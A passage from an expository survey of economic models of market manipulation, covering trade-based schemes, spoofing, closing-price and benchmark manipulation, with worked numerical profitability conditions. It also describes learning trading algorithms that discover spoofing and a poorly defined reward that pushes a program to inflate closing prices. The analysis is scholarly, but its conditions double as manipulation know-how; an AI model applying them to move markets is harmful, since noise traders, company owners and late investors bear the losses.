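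The result depends on the trader having time to recover the early loss. Takayama, in *Market Price Manipulation in a Sequential Trade Model*, notes that manipulation disappears if each trader can trade only once, and that nobody manipulates in the final round. The result also depends on market makers being unsure whether an informed trader is present. Competition may not prevent manipulation. Chakraborty and Yilmaz find that adding a second trader with identical information does not change the result, since both traders benefit from convincing the market that there is no information. Their later paper adds rational traders who know less than the insider but more than the market makers. These traders copy the insider's orders, which gives the insider another reason to place misleading ones.

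### Short selling that damages the company

In the models so far, trading doesn't affect what the share is eventually worth. Goldstein and Guembel (2008), in *Manipulation and the Allocational Role of Prices*, consider a company whose managers look at its share price when deciding whether to invest. A trader with no information can then profit from short selling, which means selling borrowed shares and buying them back later at a lower price.

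Suppose a project will add $12 to the value of each share if conditions are good and subtract $8 if they are bad, with equal probability. The average gain is $2, so without further information the managers would go ahead. A speculator has a 90% chance of knowing the true conditions. There are two rounds of trading, and in each a noise trader buys one share, sells one or does nothing, with equal probability. The market maker and the managers see only the total of the two traders' orders. If the total rules out the possibility that the speculator is buying on good news, the project's expected value is negative and the managers cancel it.

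Now suppose the speculator knows nothing, and sells one share short in each round if the first sale isn't detected. Prices here cover only the project, not the company's other assets.

- With probability 2/3, the total gives the speculator away in the first round. The price drops to zero at once and the speculator earns nothing.
- With probability 2/9, a noise purchase hides the first sale, which brings in $4.27, but the second sale is visible. The managers cancel and the speculator earns $4.27.
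- With probability 1/9, noise purchases hide both sales. The project goes ahead, the shares are worth $2 on average, and the speculator earns $2.27 on the first and nothing on the second.

The expected profit is $1.20. Of this, 76 cents arises because the first-round price of $4.27 includes the chance that the managers will learn from later trading to avoid a bad project, while the speculator knows that later trading won't provide this information. The other 44 cents come from making the managers cancel a project that would have been worth $2 on average. To an outsider, the short selling, falling price and subsequent cancellation could look like successful informed trading.

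The noise traders and the company's owners both lose money. When an uninformed speculator sells in the first round, the project's expected contribution falls from 67 cents a share to 22 cents. The managers still benefit from following the price, because the speculator is usually informed. If manipulation made the price useless to them, they would ignore the price and the manipulation would stop working.

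Buying would not work the same way, because if it pushed the managers into a bad project, the speculator would own shares in the damaged company. Goldstein and Guembel also prove that an uninformed speculator never trades in the first round if the managers already know the true conditions. With only one round of trading, the speculator makes no profit because the sale price already reflects the damage.

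### Investors who won't sell at a loss

The manipulator doesn't need private information either. In an expanded version of *Behavior Based Manipulation*, Mei, Wu and Zhou (2004) assume that everybody could know the asset's true value, which never changes. Their manipulator exploits the disposition effect, people's tendency to sell shares that have risen since they bought them and keep those that have fallen.

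Three groups trade in the model. Ordinary investors arrive in each period, and some of them buy a share. These buyers sell as soon as they have made a profit and, in the simplest case, never sell otherwise. Arbitrageurs sell when the price rises and buy when it falls. The manipulator is rich enough to set the price by covering any gap between what the others buy and what they sell.

Suppose a share is worth $10 and the arbitrageurs sell 200 shares for every $1 the price rises. The manipulator raises the price to $16 in six steps of $1. At each step, 800 ordinary investors sell at a profit and 800 new ones buy, so the manipulator has to buy only the arbitrageurs' 200 shares. By the end, the manipulator holds 1,200 shares, bought at an average of $13.50.

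The price then stays at $16 for three periods, and in each one the manipulator sells 400 shares to new investors. Nobody else sells, because the arbitrageurs are waiting for the price to move and the ordinary investors who still hold shares paid $16 and have no profit to take. When the price returns to $10, those who bought at $16 have lost $12,000 in total. Of this, $3,000 went to the manipulator, $4,800 to investors who sold on the way up, and $4,200 to the arbitrageurs.

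Mei and colleagues suggest that people keep buying because early investors do make money and newcomers are too optimistic about their own chances. The strategy doesn't require investors to chase the trend. Trend chasing can even hurt the manipulator, because people who bought during the rise may later sell in competition with the manipulator. With these numbers, if half of the 800 investors holding at the peak were willing to sell without a profit in the next period, they would meet all the new demand and the manipulator could not sell at $16.

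The manipulator also has to sell gradually. Selling all 1,200 shares in one period would mean selling 800 of them to the arbitrageurs, which would push the price down to $12 and turn the profit into a loss of $1,800. If the arbitrageurs traded ten times as aggressively, the same 1,200 shares would raise the price by only ten cents a step and the profit would fall to $300. The profit would approach zero as they traded even more aggressively. But the arbitrageurs also profit from the manipulation, so they would lose that income if they traded aggressively enough to prevent it.

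### Traders who follow trends

*Market Manipulation, Bubbles, Corners, and Short Squeezes* (Jarrow, 1992) defines manipulation strictly as a strategy that makes a large trader money without any risk. Such strategies can exist if prices have momentum, so that a rise the trader causes today tends to raise prices later. The trader starts a trend and then sells into it. If the price depended only on the trader's current holding, as in Guéant's model, selling would reverse the effect of buying. With momentum, the price also depends on how the trader built up the holding. *Market Manipulation* (Jiang, Mahoney and Mei, 2004) describes Jarrow's model as one in which small traders buy after they see the large trader's holding grow.

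Positive-feedback traders, who buy after prices rise and sell after they fall, are a simpler source of momentum. *Price Manipulation with Positive Feedback Traders* (Ohashi, 2011) adds them to a market where each share bought permanently raises the price by λ and every order trades at a price that includes its own full impact. Without feedback traders, a round trip in this market always loses money. The feedback traders order β shares for every dollar the price rose in the previous round.

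One share bought by a speculator raises the price by λ, so the feedback traders buy βλ shares in the next round, then (βλ)² in the round after, and so on. If the speculator sells in round N, the profit is

λ × [βλ + (βλ)² + … + (βλ)^(N−1) − 1]

The powers of βλ are the price rises that the feedback traders cause, and the −1 is the impact of the speculator's own sale. Ohashi calculates that, with β = 3 and eight rounds, the speculator gains about 3.46 when λ is 11/30, gains 0.40 when λ is 1/4, and loses 0.05 when λ is 1/8.

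With unlimited rounds, the powers of βλ add up to more than 1 if βλ is above ½. A patient speculator can therefore profit if each share bought draws more than half a share of new buying in the next round. A deep market protects against this because the initial purchase barely moves the price, so the feedback traders hardly react.

Liquidity suppliers can also prevent the manipulator's profit by pricing in the feedback traders' orders, but Ohashi finds that they have to forecast those orders fairly accurately. If they are unaware of the feedback traders, competition between them may not prevent the profit. When the price returns to its starting point, the feedback traders bear the loss.

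### Must destabilising speculation lose money?

Milton Friedman argued in 1953 that speculators who destabilise prices must lose money. To push prices further from their proper level, they would have to buy high and sell low, and their losses would eventually drive them out of the market. Jiang and colleagues cite this as a reason to doubt that an uninformed trader could profit from buying and then selling.

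The manipulator in Mei, Wu and Zhou's model is a counterexample to Friedman's reasoning. The asset is always worth $10, but the manipulator buys it at an average of $13.50, pushing the price further above its value, and then sells at $16 for a profit. Friedman's reasoning works if other people's demand depends only on the current price and the asset's value. It can fail when a speculator's earlier trades change what others believe, what they are willing to sell, or what a company does.

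Informed speculators can also cause this. Ohashi contrasts his results with a 1990 model by De Long, Shleifer, Summers and Waldmann, in which speculators who expect a high value buy first and feedback traders then push the price above that value. In *Is Rational Speculation in the Presence of Positive Feedback Traders Destabilizing* (2023), the price reaction becomes much stronger as the ratio of rational to passive investors approaches an intermediate value.

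Friedman's claim is therefore false as a general law, but it still describes many markets well, including those where arbitrage is strong or feedback trading is weak. Manipulation seems most durable in the models of Allen and Gale, Chakraborty and Yilmaz, and Goldstein and Guembel, because everyone in their equilibria already takes into account that it may happen. Profits from investors' habits last only as long as the habits do, and the models of Mei and colleagues and of Ohashi don't let losing investors learn from their losses. None of this shows how often manipulation pays in practice. Even the notorious American stock pools of the 1920s, groups that traded a chosen stock together, look more like informed traders than manipulators in Jiang and colleagues' data.

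| Model | Condition for profit | Manipulator's strategy | Who loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allen and Gale | Investors think a large buyer may be informed | Buy as an informed trader would, then sell before the value is known | Investors who buy from the manipulator |
| Allen and Gorton | Purchases are more likely than sales to be informed, and dealers don't allow for manipulators | Buy several times, then sell | Dealers |
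| Chakraborty and Yilmaz | Market makers are unsure whether the trader is informed, and enough rounds remain | Trade against one's own information, then with it | Noise traders |
| Goldstein and Guembel | Managers learn from the share price, and there is more than one round | Sell short without information, then sell more | Noise traders and the company's owners |
| Mei and colleagues | Investors are reluctant to sell at a loss, and arbitrage is limited | Raise the price in steps, then sell slowly | Investors who buy near the peak |
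| Jarrow | Prices have momentum | Start a trend, then trade against it | Traders who join the trend late |
| Ohashi | Feedback traders respond strongly, and liquidity suppliers don't allow for them | Buy once, wait, then sell | Feedback traders, once the price falls back |

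## When placing and cancelling orders is profitable

The manipulators in the models so far influence the price by trading, which costs them money. A spoofer tries to avoid this cost by placing false orders and cancelling them, but risks somebody accepting an order before it can be cancelled.

Suppose a trader wants to buy m units and first posts a false sell order for Q units. Other traders read the order as selling pressure, and the trader then buys at a price that is lower by Δ. But with probability p somebody accepts the false order, and undoing that sale costs the trader L per unit. Spoofing pays if

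mΔ > pQL

If m is 1,000 and Δ is $0.01, the trader saves $10. If Q is 10,000 and L is $0.02, an unwanted sale costs $200. Spoofing is therefore profitable when p is below 5%. If the order can be partly filled, the trader breaks even when 500 of the 10,000 units sell on average. Doubling the false order halves the break-even probability to 2.5%, unless the larger order also moves the price further. Any expected fine adds to the right-hand side.

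The inequality takes Δ as given. But Δ would be zero if other traders ignored orders that might be false, so a theory of spoofing has to explain why they don't.

### Why cancelled orders still move prices

Williams and Skrzypacz (2021), in *Spoofing in Equilibrium*, show that traders can have good reason to respond to orders they know may be false. Their model replaces the order book with a single market maker, who sets prices to break even on average and deals with one trader at each of two dates. Some traders are informed and the rest are noise traders. Most traders of each kind get only one chance to trade and sometimes cancel for innocent reasons, such as a client changing their mind. A minority deal with the market maker at both dates and can cancel on purpose, and the market maker cannot tell any of these types apart.

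Suppose a share is worth $9 or $11 with equal probability and half the traders are informed. A trader who buys without first placing a sell order pays $10.50, because a buyer is equally likely to know that the share is worth $11 or to know nothing. Suppose instead that the market maker sees a sell order, a cancellation and then a purchase. If these came from two sincere traders, the sell order and the purchase offset each other and the share is worth $10 on average. If they came from one spoofer, the purchase is as informative as any other and the share is worth $10.50 on average.

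If 30% of traders can spoof and all of them do, and the others cancel 60% of their orders, there is a 66% chance that this sequence came from a spoofer. The market maker therefore charges $10.33. The spoofer saves 17 cents, even though the market maker knows exactly how common spoofing is.

The spoofer's saving comes at the expense of sincere traders. Someone who buys after another person's genuine cancellation also pays $10.33, but would pay $10.00 if nobody spoofed. If sincere traders never cancelled, a cancelled order would reveal a spoofer and wouldn't affect the price. Williams and Skrzypacz conclude that high-frequency traders who often cancel orders for legitimate reasons make spoofing more attractive to others.

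In this model, spoofing makes a purchase cheaper but not necessarily profitable. A share is worth $10 on average to a trader with no information, so buying it at $10.33 still loses money on average and only makes sense if the trader has another reason to buy. A trader who knows the share is worth $11 profits, and anyone who has to buy anyway gains by paying less.

### Why spoofing peaks in the middle

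Spoofing becomes less profitable as more traders do it, because the market maker trusts cancelled orders less. If each spoofer faces an expected penalty k, traders take up spoofing until the saving has fallen to k. Williams and Skrzypacz derive the share of traders who then spoof:

s = c × n × (i − k) × (1 − i²) / 2k

Here i is the share of traders who are informed, c is the chance that a sincere trader cancels, and n is the share of traders who have no opportunity to spoof. The formula applies when s is between zero and the share of traders who have that opportunity.

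With the numbers above and an expected penalty of 20 cents a share, about 10% of traders spoof if 30% are informed. The share who spoof rises to 24% if half are informed, peaks at 27% when about 65% are, and falls to 14% when 90% are.

The factor (i − k) reflects how far orders move prices. When few traders are informed, an order carries little information, so a false one has little effect on the price. If only 20% are informed, a direct purchase costs $10.20, and no false order can save more than the 20-cent penalty. The factor (1 − i²) reflects how easily a spoofer can hide. Informed traders all trade in the same direction, so when most traders are informed, a sale followed by a purchase is unlikely to come from two sincere traders.

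Markets with more informed traders have wider spreads and larger price impact. The model therefore predicts that spoofing is most common in markets with intermediate liquidity, which contradicts the usual view that manipulation is worse the thinner the market is.

Spoofing also makes the market work less well. Williams and Skrzypacz compare their equilibrium with one in which the same traders cannot place false orders. In an example with 70% informed traders and a true value of $11, spoofing lowers the average price that buyers pay at the second date from $10.77 to $10.75, and the average price that sellers receive from $9.69 to $9.56. Both prices are further from the true value, and the gap between them widens from $1.08 to $1.19. Volatility also rises, because false orders push the price away from the true value and it later returns.

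A false order in one asset can also move the price of a related one. The effect is weaker because the two assets' values are imperfectly correlated, so this kind of spoofing is less profitable and a smaller expected penalty is enough to stop it.

### A market maker with no action called spoofing

Williams and Skrzypacz's traders knowingly choose whether to spoof. Cartea, Jaimungal and Wang (2020), in *Spoofing and Price Manipulation in Order-Driven Markets*, likewise give a seller the explicit option of placing false buy orders, which it weighs against an expected fine. Cartea, Chang and García-Arenas showed in *Spoofing Order Books with Learning Algorithms*, first circulated in 2023, that a program can arrive at the same behavior without such an option. The fullest and latest version of this work is in a doctoral thesis, *Information-based models in centralised and decentralised exchanges*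 (García Arenas, 2025).

The trader is a market maker. At each step it observes its inventory, q, and the imbalance between the quantities waiting at the best bid and the best offer. The book is buy-heavy if the quantity at the bid is more than twice that at the offer, sell-heavy if the quantity at the offer is more than twice that at the bid, and neutral otherwise.

The market maker then chooses one of seven actions:

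- post a small buy or sell limit order, for one unit
- post a large buy or sell limit order
- buy or sell one unit with a market order
- do nothing

Any limit order that hasn't filled expires before the next step. At most one unit of a large order can fill. A limit order that fills earns half the spread, and a market order costs half the spread. The midpoint between the bid and the offer moves up or down at random. The market maker maximises the expected discounted sum of

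change in wealth − α × (inventory after the action)²

The parameter α measures its dislike of inventory risk. Apart from this term, it has a pure profit objective.

None of the seven actions is manipulative by itself, but a sequence of them can be. The reward has no term for manipulation. A market maker that holds inventory, and so wants to sell, posts a large buy order, which makes the book buy-heavy, and then a sell order. Other traders expect the price to rise and send market orders to buy, so the sell order is more likely to fill.

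However, the designer does give the agent an action whose only advantage is its effect on other traders, without labelling it as spoofing. A small and a large buy order have the same chance of filling and the same immediate payoff, so they differ only in that the large one tilts the order book. García Arenas acknowledges that a market maker who didn't want to manipulate would never use the large order.

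### How tolerance for inventory makes it optimal

García Arenas estimated how often one-unit limit orders would fill, using Nasdaq data from April 2023 and placing hypothetical orders at the back of the queue. For Amazon shares, the chances of a fill within half a second were:

| | Sell-heavy book | Neutral book | Buy-heavy book |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy order | 8.6% | 5.7% | 4.8% |
| Sell order | 4.5% | 5.7% | 9.3% |

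Suppose the market maker holds one unit and the book will stay sell-heavy unless it intervenes. If it posts two small sell orders, one after the other, the two together earn 0.09 half-spreads on average. If it first posts a large buy order that makes the book buy-heavy, the buy order earns 0.086 and the sell order that follows earns 0.093, for a total of 0.18, which doubles its income from the spread.

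Manipulation also leaves the market maker holding more inventory on average, because the large buy order may fill while the sell order doesn't. With Amazon's average spread of 1.2 cents, manipulation is better over these two steps if α is below about a tenth of a cent. Halving the spread would halve this threshold, because the gain comes entirely from spread income. Over a longer period, the extra inventory would cost more.

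The full solution has the same pattern. As α rises, the best action for a market maker with positive inventory moves through up to five options in a fixed sequence: a small buy order, a large buy order, a large sell order, a small sell order and finally a market sell order. Manipulation is optimal when α is in the range where a large buy order is best now and a sell limit order will be best once the book has tilted. A market maker that strongly dislikes inventory never manipulates, because the false order might fill. Manipulation also stops being optimal as the spread approaches zero, because selling at once with a market order then costs almost nothing.

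In the basic inequality a fill always hurts the trader, but here it can help. If α is low enough, the market maker prefers its large buy order to fill, because it earns half the spread and can then resell quickly in the buy-heavy book. At higher values of α, it prefers the order not to fill. The 2023 paper called both cases spoofing. García Arenas uses the term only for the second case and describes the first as manipulation for a round-trip trade.

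### Conditions that guarantee manipulation

The theorem in García Arenas assumes that sell orders fill most often in a buy-heavy book and least often in a sell-heavy one, and that the reverse holds for buy orders. It then requires the following:

- In a buy-heavy book, sell orders are more likely to fill than buy orders. In a sell-heavy book, buy orders are more likely to fill than sell orders.
- A large buy order makes a buy-heavy book more likely at the next step than it would otherwise be, and makes the other two states less likely. Large sell orders do the same for a sell-heavy book.
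- The chance that a sell order fills in a buy-heavy book is close to the chance that a buy order fills in a sell-heavy one.

How close these chances must be depends on the market. Suppose buy orders in a sell-heavy book have the higher chance and large orders always tilt the book. The difference must then be less than

(A − N) × the smaller of P(neutral | sell-heavy) / P(sell-heavy | sell-heavy) and P(neutral | neutral) / P(sell-heavy | neutral)

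A is the chance that a sell order fills in a buy-heavy book, and N is the higher of the two chances in a neutral book. P(neutral | sell-heavy) is the probability that a sell-heavy book will be neutral at the next step if nobody posts a large order. The other conditional probabilities are defined the same way.

If all the conditions hold, there is a range of α in which the optimal strategy manipulates when the market maker has inventory to sell in a sell-heavy book, or needs to buy in a buy-heavy one. In a neutral book it manipulates on one side only. With large orders that always work and a discount factor δ, that side is positive inventory if

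b − a > δ/(1 + δ) × (B − A)

where b and a are the chances that buy and sell orders fill in a neutral book, and B is the chance that a buy order fills in a sell-heavy one. If the inequality is reversed, it is negative inventory.

The result applies to any algorithm that finds the optimal stationary strategy, meaning the best fixed rule that depends only on the current state. Standard methods such as value iteration and Q-learning do this under suitable conditions. The theorem establishes what is optimal in the model but assumes that the algorithm can find it. Q-learning needs to try every action many times in a market that doesn't change, which would be expensive with real money. In simulated markets, though, learning agents have discovered spoofing on their own.

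In the 2024 slides *Spoofing and Manipulating Order Books with Learning Algorithms*, the first condition was enough when a large order always tilts the book. The later thesis also requires the third, because otherwise a small honest order might do better than a large one.

### What the Nasdaq data show

The first condition holds for all six stocks that García Arenas examined (Apple, Amazon, Cisco, Intel, Microsoft and Tesla) at time steps of half a second, one second and five seconds. The thesis reports that the third condition fails in only one of the 18 cases, Microsoft at half a second. But the condition as stated in the thesis also fails for Microsoft at one second and Apple at half a second. For Apple, the two chances differ by 1.9 percentage points, above the limit of 1.4. These failures don't rule out manipulation, because the conditions are sufficient but not necessary.

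García Arenas also solved for the optimal strategy numerically and simulated it. With α at 0.0001 and no initial inventory, the market maker averaged 27 manipulative sequences for Amazon and 37 for Cisco over 50 half-second steps. Manipulation remained optimal in versions of the model with a fixed end to trading, a trend in the price, several price levels, or two units of the large order filling.

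There is also an upper limit on α beyond which manipulation is certain not to be optimal, but it is too high to be much use as a safeguard. For Cisco at half a second, it reaches almost $30, compared with a spread of about one cent.

The second condition is the weakest part of the argument. The data show how quickly orders fill when the book is already imbalanced, but not what happens after someone creates the imbalance with a false order. A book may have more buy orders because many people want to buy, and those people would also send more market orders. A false order creates the same imbalance without that demand. It must also still have an effect after it expires. García Arenas argues, plausibly, that it does because other traders react with a delay and add orders on the same side, but assumes the size of the effect instead of measuring it.

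For most of the stocks, a large order would have to tilt the book in at least 50% to 80% of attempts, depending on the stock and the step length. For Cisco and Intel, it would have to succeed 80% to 96% of the time because their books change state slowly. The size of the order needed also varies. At average queue lengths, making a book buy-heavy takes an extra buy order of about 125 shares for Microsoft but 2,000 for Cisco. The larger order carries more risk, but the basic model ignores this difference because it allows only one unit of any order to fill.

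### Markets that react to imbalance

In *On Detecting Spoofing Strategies in High Frequency Trading*, Tao, Day and colleagues (2020) let the size and position of the false order vary. Their trader aims to buy a given number of shares as cheaply as possible.

In the simplest example, the trader wants two shares, and one is on offer at $10 and another at $11. Buying both now costs $21. In the next period all prices will rise or fall by $1, so waiting costs $23 or $19, which averages $21 if both are equally likely. Suppose that a false sell order for one share, posted $1 above the best offer, reduces the chance of a rise from 50% to 45%. Waiting then costs $20.80 on average, a saving of $0.20. If a large market order fills the false order, the trader has to buy the share back at an average loss of $1. Spoofing is therefore profitable on average if the chance of the false order being filled is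 below 20%.

In the general model the next price move depends on the imbalance, I, which is the quantity bid divided by the total quantity bid and offered, with a weight wₖ for orders k levels from the best price. A false sell order lowers I and so lowers the expected price. Spoofing cannot pay if, at every level k,

2rμ × I(1 − I) × wₖ ≤ r fₖ + gₖ

The trader wants r times the quantity on offer at each price level, and μ is the expected price rise, in ticks (the smallest possible price change), when the book consists almost entirely of bids. fₖ is the chance that a market order reaches the false order, and gₖ is the average number of ticks by which the price passes it, counting zero when it doesn't. The left-hand side is the saving from the first false share and the right-hand side is its expected cost, so this is a version of the opening inequality in which the market determines the size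 of the price effect.

For example, let r and μ both be 1, let the book be balanced so that I is ½, and let wₖ be 0.2. The left-hand side is then 0.10. If fₖ and gₖ are both 0.04, the right-hand side is 0.08 and spoofing pays. If both are 0.06, it doesn't. Even at the lower risk of 0.04, spoofing doesn't pay if the book is already lopsided, with I at 0.1, because the left-hand side falls to 0.036. When I is above ½, the trader may do better by buying at once, so a failure of the condition no longer proves that spoofing pays.

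The trader should keep adding to the false order until the saving from another share equals its expected cost. Orders further from the best price are less likely to fill. When Tao and colleagues fitted the model to 2017 data on Canadian stocks, imbalance at these deeper levels also often influenced prices more than imbalance at the best price. Together these effects favour placing false orders a moderate distance from the best price. Distance also matters in *Learning the Spoofability of Limit Order Books With Interpretable Probabilistic Neural Networks* (Fabre and Challet, 2025), which estimates that 31% of large orders on a cryptocurrency exchange could have spoofed the market. This figure reflects how prices respond to such orders, not how many of the traders intended to deceive anyone.

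Tao and colleagues also consider a trader who has no position to acquire and wants only to profit from a round trip. The trader posts a false sell order, buys with a market order after the price falls, and sells with another market order after the price recovers. This is profitable only if the false order pushes I below ½ − h/μ, where h is half the spread in ticks. With a spread of one tick, this is impossible if μ is 1. If μ is 2, I has to fall below ¼, which means the volume of sell orders must be more than three times the volume of buy orders.

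### Where the models agree and differ

Spoofing works in all three models because traders can usually learn something from other traders' unfilled orders. It depends on honest orders, just as trade-based manipulation depends on informed trading. If nobody reacted to the order book, spoofing would not work, but traders would also lose useful information.

The models differ on how the spread affects spoofing. A wider spread encourages spoofing in García Arenas's model, where the spoofer is a market maker who earns the spread by trading with limit orders, but discourages it in Tao and colleagues' model, where the spoofer pays the spread by making a round trip with market orders. In Williams and Skrzypacz's model, the spread depends on how many traders are informed, and spoofing first increases and then decreases as spreads widen. A study that compared spoofing across markets without recording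 how the spoofers traded could therefore find almost any relationship between spoofing and the spread.

The models also differ in what a false order costs the trader. In Tao and colleagues' model, a trader who has shares to buy always loses if the false order is filled, but a round-trip trader can gain by selling above the best offer and buying back once prices have returned to normal. García Arenas's market maker also sometimes wants the order to be filled. Williams and Skrzypacz's spoofers can always cancel in time, so only the expected penalty deters them.

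The most important difference between the models is whether other traders adapt to spoofing. In Williams and Skrzypacz's model, the market maker takes the possibility of spoofing into account, which reduces the profit from it but doesn't eliminate it. In the other two models, the market responds to false orders in the same way no matter how many came before. Their estimates are therefore most relevant to a trader who spoofs rarely, or to a program training against recorded data, which can't react to the program's orders.

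## When the goal is a position or a price-linked payoff

When the value of a trader's holding depends on the price, as Boesky's did, the size of the holding mostly determines whether manipulation is profitable. Manipulation can be profitable even in markets where every round trip loses money.

### How large the holding has to be

Suppose a trader holds N contracts, each paying its owner the closing price of a share in cash. Just before the close, the trader buys q shares. Each purchase raises the price by λ, so the closing price is λq higher and the contracts pay an extra λNq. The price climbs steadily during the buying, so the trader pays λq/2 above the starting price on average. If the price then falls back to where it started, the shares are worth λq²/2 less than they cost. The net gain is

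λNq − λq²/2 = λ(Nq − q²/2)

The profit is greatest at q = N, where it equals λN²/2. The first share bought has almost no impact cost but raises the payoff of all N contracts, so some manipulation is always profitable if trading is free.

Now let each share bought cost an extra c dollars in spread and fees, including the cost of selling it again later. The first share adds λN to the contracts and costs c, so manipulation pays only if

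N > c/λ

and the best purchase falls to N − c/λ.

With N = 100,000, λ = $0.00001 and c = $0.02, the trader holds far more than the threshold of 2,000 contracts. Before trading costs, the best plan is to buy 100,000 shares, which raises the closing price by $1. The contracts gain $100,000 and the shares lose $50,000, for a net gain of $50,000. Trading costs reduce the best purchase to 98,000 shares and the gain to about $48,000. A trader with only 1,000 contracts would gain $0.01 on them by buying the first share, but would pay $0.02 in trading costs.

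The threshold is still c/λ if the trader pays all of its own impact instead of half, as in Kyle's model, where the whole order trades at the final price. The best purchase is then N/2, and the gain halves to $25,000. The assumption that the price falls back reduces the manipulator's gain. If the impact lasted until the trader had resold the shares, the purchase and sale would break even and the trader would keep the full λNq.

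The same reasoning gives a trader who is short N contracts a reason to sell. N can also be the number of shares in a holding that will be valued at the closing price. Hillion and Suominen (*The Manipulation of Closing Prices*, 2004) note that large, aggressive orders on the Paris Bourse were most frequent in the last ten seconds of trading, and cite an argument that brokers or their customers push the closing price to show higher trading profits.

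A carelessly defined profit objective can create this incentive even for a trader that starts with no holding. Suppose a program's reward is the value of its account at the closing price. Buying q shares raises the price by λq, but the program pays an average of only λq/2 per share above the starting price, so it earns λq²/2 on paper. That profit disappears when the price falls back, after the program has received its reward.

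### Futures that settle in cash

A manipulator can't profit from a price-linked contract if the seller has already included the effect of the manipulation in its price. Kumar and Seppi (1992), in *Futures Manipulation with "Cash Settlement"*, show that even a trader with no information can profit. In their two-period model, the trader first takes a futures position and then profits by trading the underlying asset to move the price at which the futures settle. Corners and squeezes are impossible in this model because nobody has to deliver the asset.

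Under Kyle's pricing rule, it matters that the position is secret. If market makers knew that the trader was long 20,000 contracts, they would expect it to buy 10,000 shares and would subtract those shares from the order flow before setting the price. If they think the trader is equally likely to be long or short, they expect its purchases and sales to average zero, so they subtract nothing and its trades move the price.

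They can, however, treat the manipulator as another source of noise. In the earlier example of the $40 stock, λ was $0.000004 and noise trading had a standard deviation of 10,000 shares. Suppose a manipulator joins the market with a futures position that averages zero and has a standard deviation of 20,000 contracts, and orders half as many shares as it holds contracts. Orders are then less informative about the asset's value, so λ falls to about $0.0000028. A manipulator with 20,000 contracts gains about $283, compared with $400 at the old λ, and would gain only about $40 if it were one of 100 such manipulators acting independently.

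Kumar and Seppi likewise find that manipulators' profits fall to zero as their number grows, but that manipulation still affects the market's liquidity. They interpret manipulation as a form of "endogenous noise trading", meaning noise that arises from traders' own incentives.

Competition in the underlying market also reduces manipulation. *Competition and Manipulation in Derivative Contract Markets* (Zhang, 2021) models n traders who hold contracts that settle at the price of an auction in which they also bid. Each contract a trader holds increases the quantity they bid for at every price by 1/(n − 1) units. With five traders, someone holding 1,000 contracts bids for 250 extra units and, if nobody else holds contracts, ends up buying 200 of them. With 21 traders, the same person bids for 50 extra units and buys about 48 of them. If the traders' total capacity to hold the asset is the same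 in both markets, the price distortion is about a sixth as large with 21 traders as with five.

Zhang also lets traders choose how many contracts to buy. They may buy more than they need to hedge their risks, because they expect to move the settlement price in their favour. But their manipulation adds noise to that price, which makes the contracts worse hedges. The traders can all end up worse off than if nobody had manipulated, and a limit on contract positions can then benefit everyone.

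Settling by delivery instead of cash doesn't remove the incentive to manipulate, and in Zhang's model it makes no difference. In *Manipulation of Cash-Settled Futures Contracts*, Pirrong (2001) finds that for any cash-settled contract, an exchange can design a delivery-settled one that is less vulnerable to cornering by a large buyer, but it will be more vulnerable to manipulation by large sellers.

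### Designing a benchmark that is harder to move

Many contracts settle at a benchmark that combines several trades, so the cost of manipulating it depends on how those trades are combined. Suppose a benchmark is the simple average of ten trades. A trader who buys ten units and overpays by $1 a unit loses $10 and raises the benchmark by ten cents, which is profitable for anyone holding more than 100 contracts. Buying only one unit reduces the cost to $1 but raises the benchmark by the same amount, because a simple average gives every trade equal weight. The manipulation is then profitable for anyone holding more than ten contracts.

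If the benchmark is a volume-weighted average price, which weights each trade by its size, the ten-unit trade raises it by only one cent, and the trader needs more than 1,000 contracts to profit. The threshold is still about 1,000 for a one-unit trade. With this benchmark, manipulation in the example is profitable once the trader's contracts exceed the total volume used to calculate the benchmark, however the trader divides its orders.

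Duffie and Dworczak (2014), in *Robust Benchmark Design*, study the choice of weights more generally. Their benchmark administrator sees only the price and size of each trade and wants the most accurate estimate of the asset's value, knowing that some traders will distort prices if it is profitable. The best rule gives almost no weight to tiny trades, because distorting them costs little. The weight then rises with size but levels off, so that traders with unusually strong incentives can't dominate the result by trading in huge amounts. In their worked examples, a weight that rises linearly with size up to a threshold and stays constant beyond it comes close to the best rule.

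This levelling off gives traders a reason to split a large order into several medium-sized ones. If the administrator can't detect or prevent splitting, the best linear unbiased rule is the volume-weighted average. The published version, *Robust benchmark design* (Duffie and Dworczak, 2021), adds an argument based on resistance to a form of collusion between traders.

If a benchmark is based on a small market, there may be no set of weights that prevents manipulation. In the model, manipulation is unavoidable when the gain from moving the benchmark is large compared with the cost of distorting a trade and with the number and size of the trades. Zhang gives the example of a natural gas benchmark for the Houston Ship Channel, based on trades of about 1.4 million units a week. Outstanding futures tied to it exceeded 75 million units for many delivery months, so a trader with 2% of them held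 a position larger than a week's trading. Even where honest trading is achievable, Duffie and Dworczak find that the most accurate benchmark usually leaves some chance of manipulation, because the weights that best discourage it waste information.

Their rules are weighted averages whose weights don't depend on the prices, which excludes the median. *Optimal Benchmark Design under Costly Manipulation* (Hernando-Veciana, 2025) compares means and medians by how much a manipulator must spend to move the benchmark to a given value. Suppose 101 prices are all $10 and somebody wants the benchmark at $11.

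- If moving a price by d dollars costs d² dollars, the cheapest way to raise the mean is to move all 101 prices by $1, which costs $101. Raising the median takes only 51 prices and $51.
- If moving a price by any amount costs a flat $1, the manipulator can raise the mean by moving a single price by $101, for $1. Raising the median still costs $51.

The mean is therefore best when costs depend only on how far prices move, and the median is best when costs depend only on how many prices move. When costs depend on both, Hernando-Veciana finds that a trimmed mean, which discards the highest and lowest prices, is best if all the honest prices are equal. The trimmed mean should discard more prices when the flat cost of moving each price matters more.

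Flat costs are typical of cryptocurrency markets, where each transaction carries the same fee whatever its size. Lending programs there use benchmarks to value collateral and automatically sell it if its value falls too low, so a manipulator may only need to push the benchmark to one particular price. Hernando-Veciana describes a trader who spent $10 million inflating the price of a token on the Mango Markets platform, borrowed more than $116 million against it and defaulted.

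### Buying in the middle of a sale

A trader with an order to sell a large holding gains from a higher price on the shares it has yet to sell, even if it has no price-linked contracts. Alfonsi, Schied and Slynko (2012), in *Order Book Resilience, Price Manipulation, and the Positive Portfolio Problem*, found that such a trader can sometimes do better by buying some shares along the way than by only selling, even when no round trip is profitable. They call this transaction-triggered price manipulation.

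In their model, price impact is linear and fades. With G(t) again standing for the fraction of impact left after time t, orders x₁, x₂ and so on, at times t₁, t₂ and so on, have an expected impact cost of

(λ/2) × the sum of xᵢ xⱼ G(|tᵢ − tⱼ|) over all i and j

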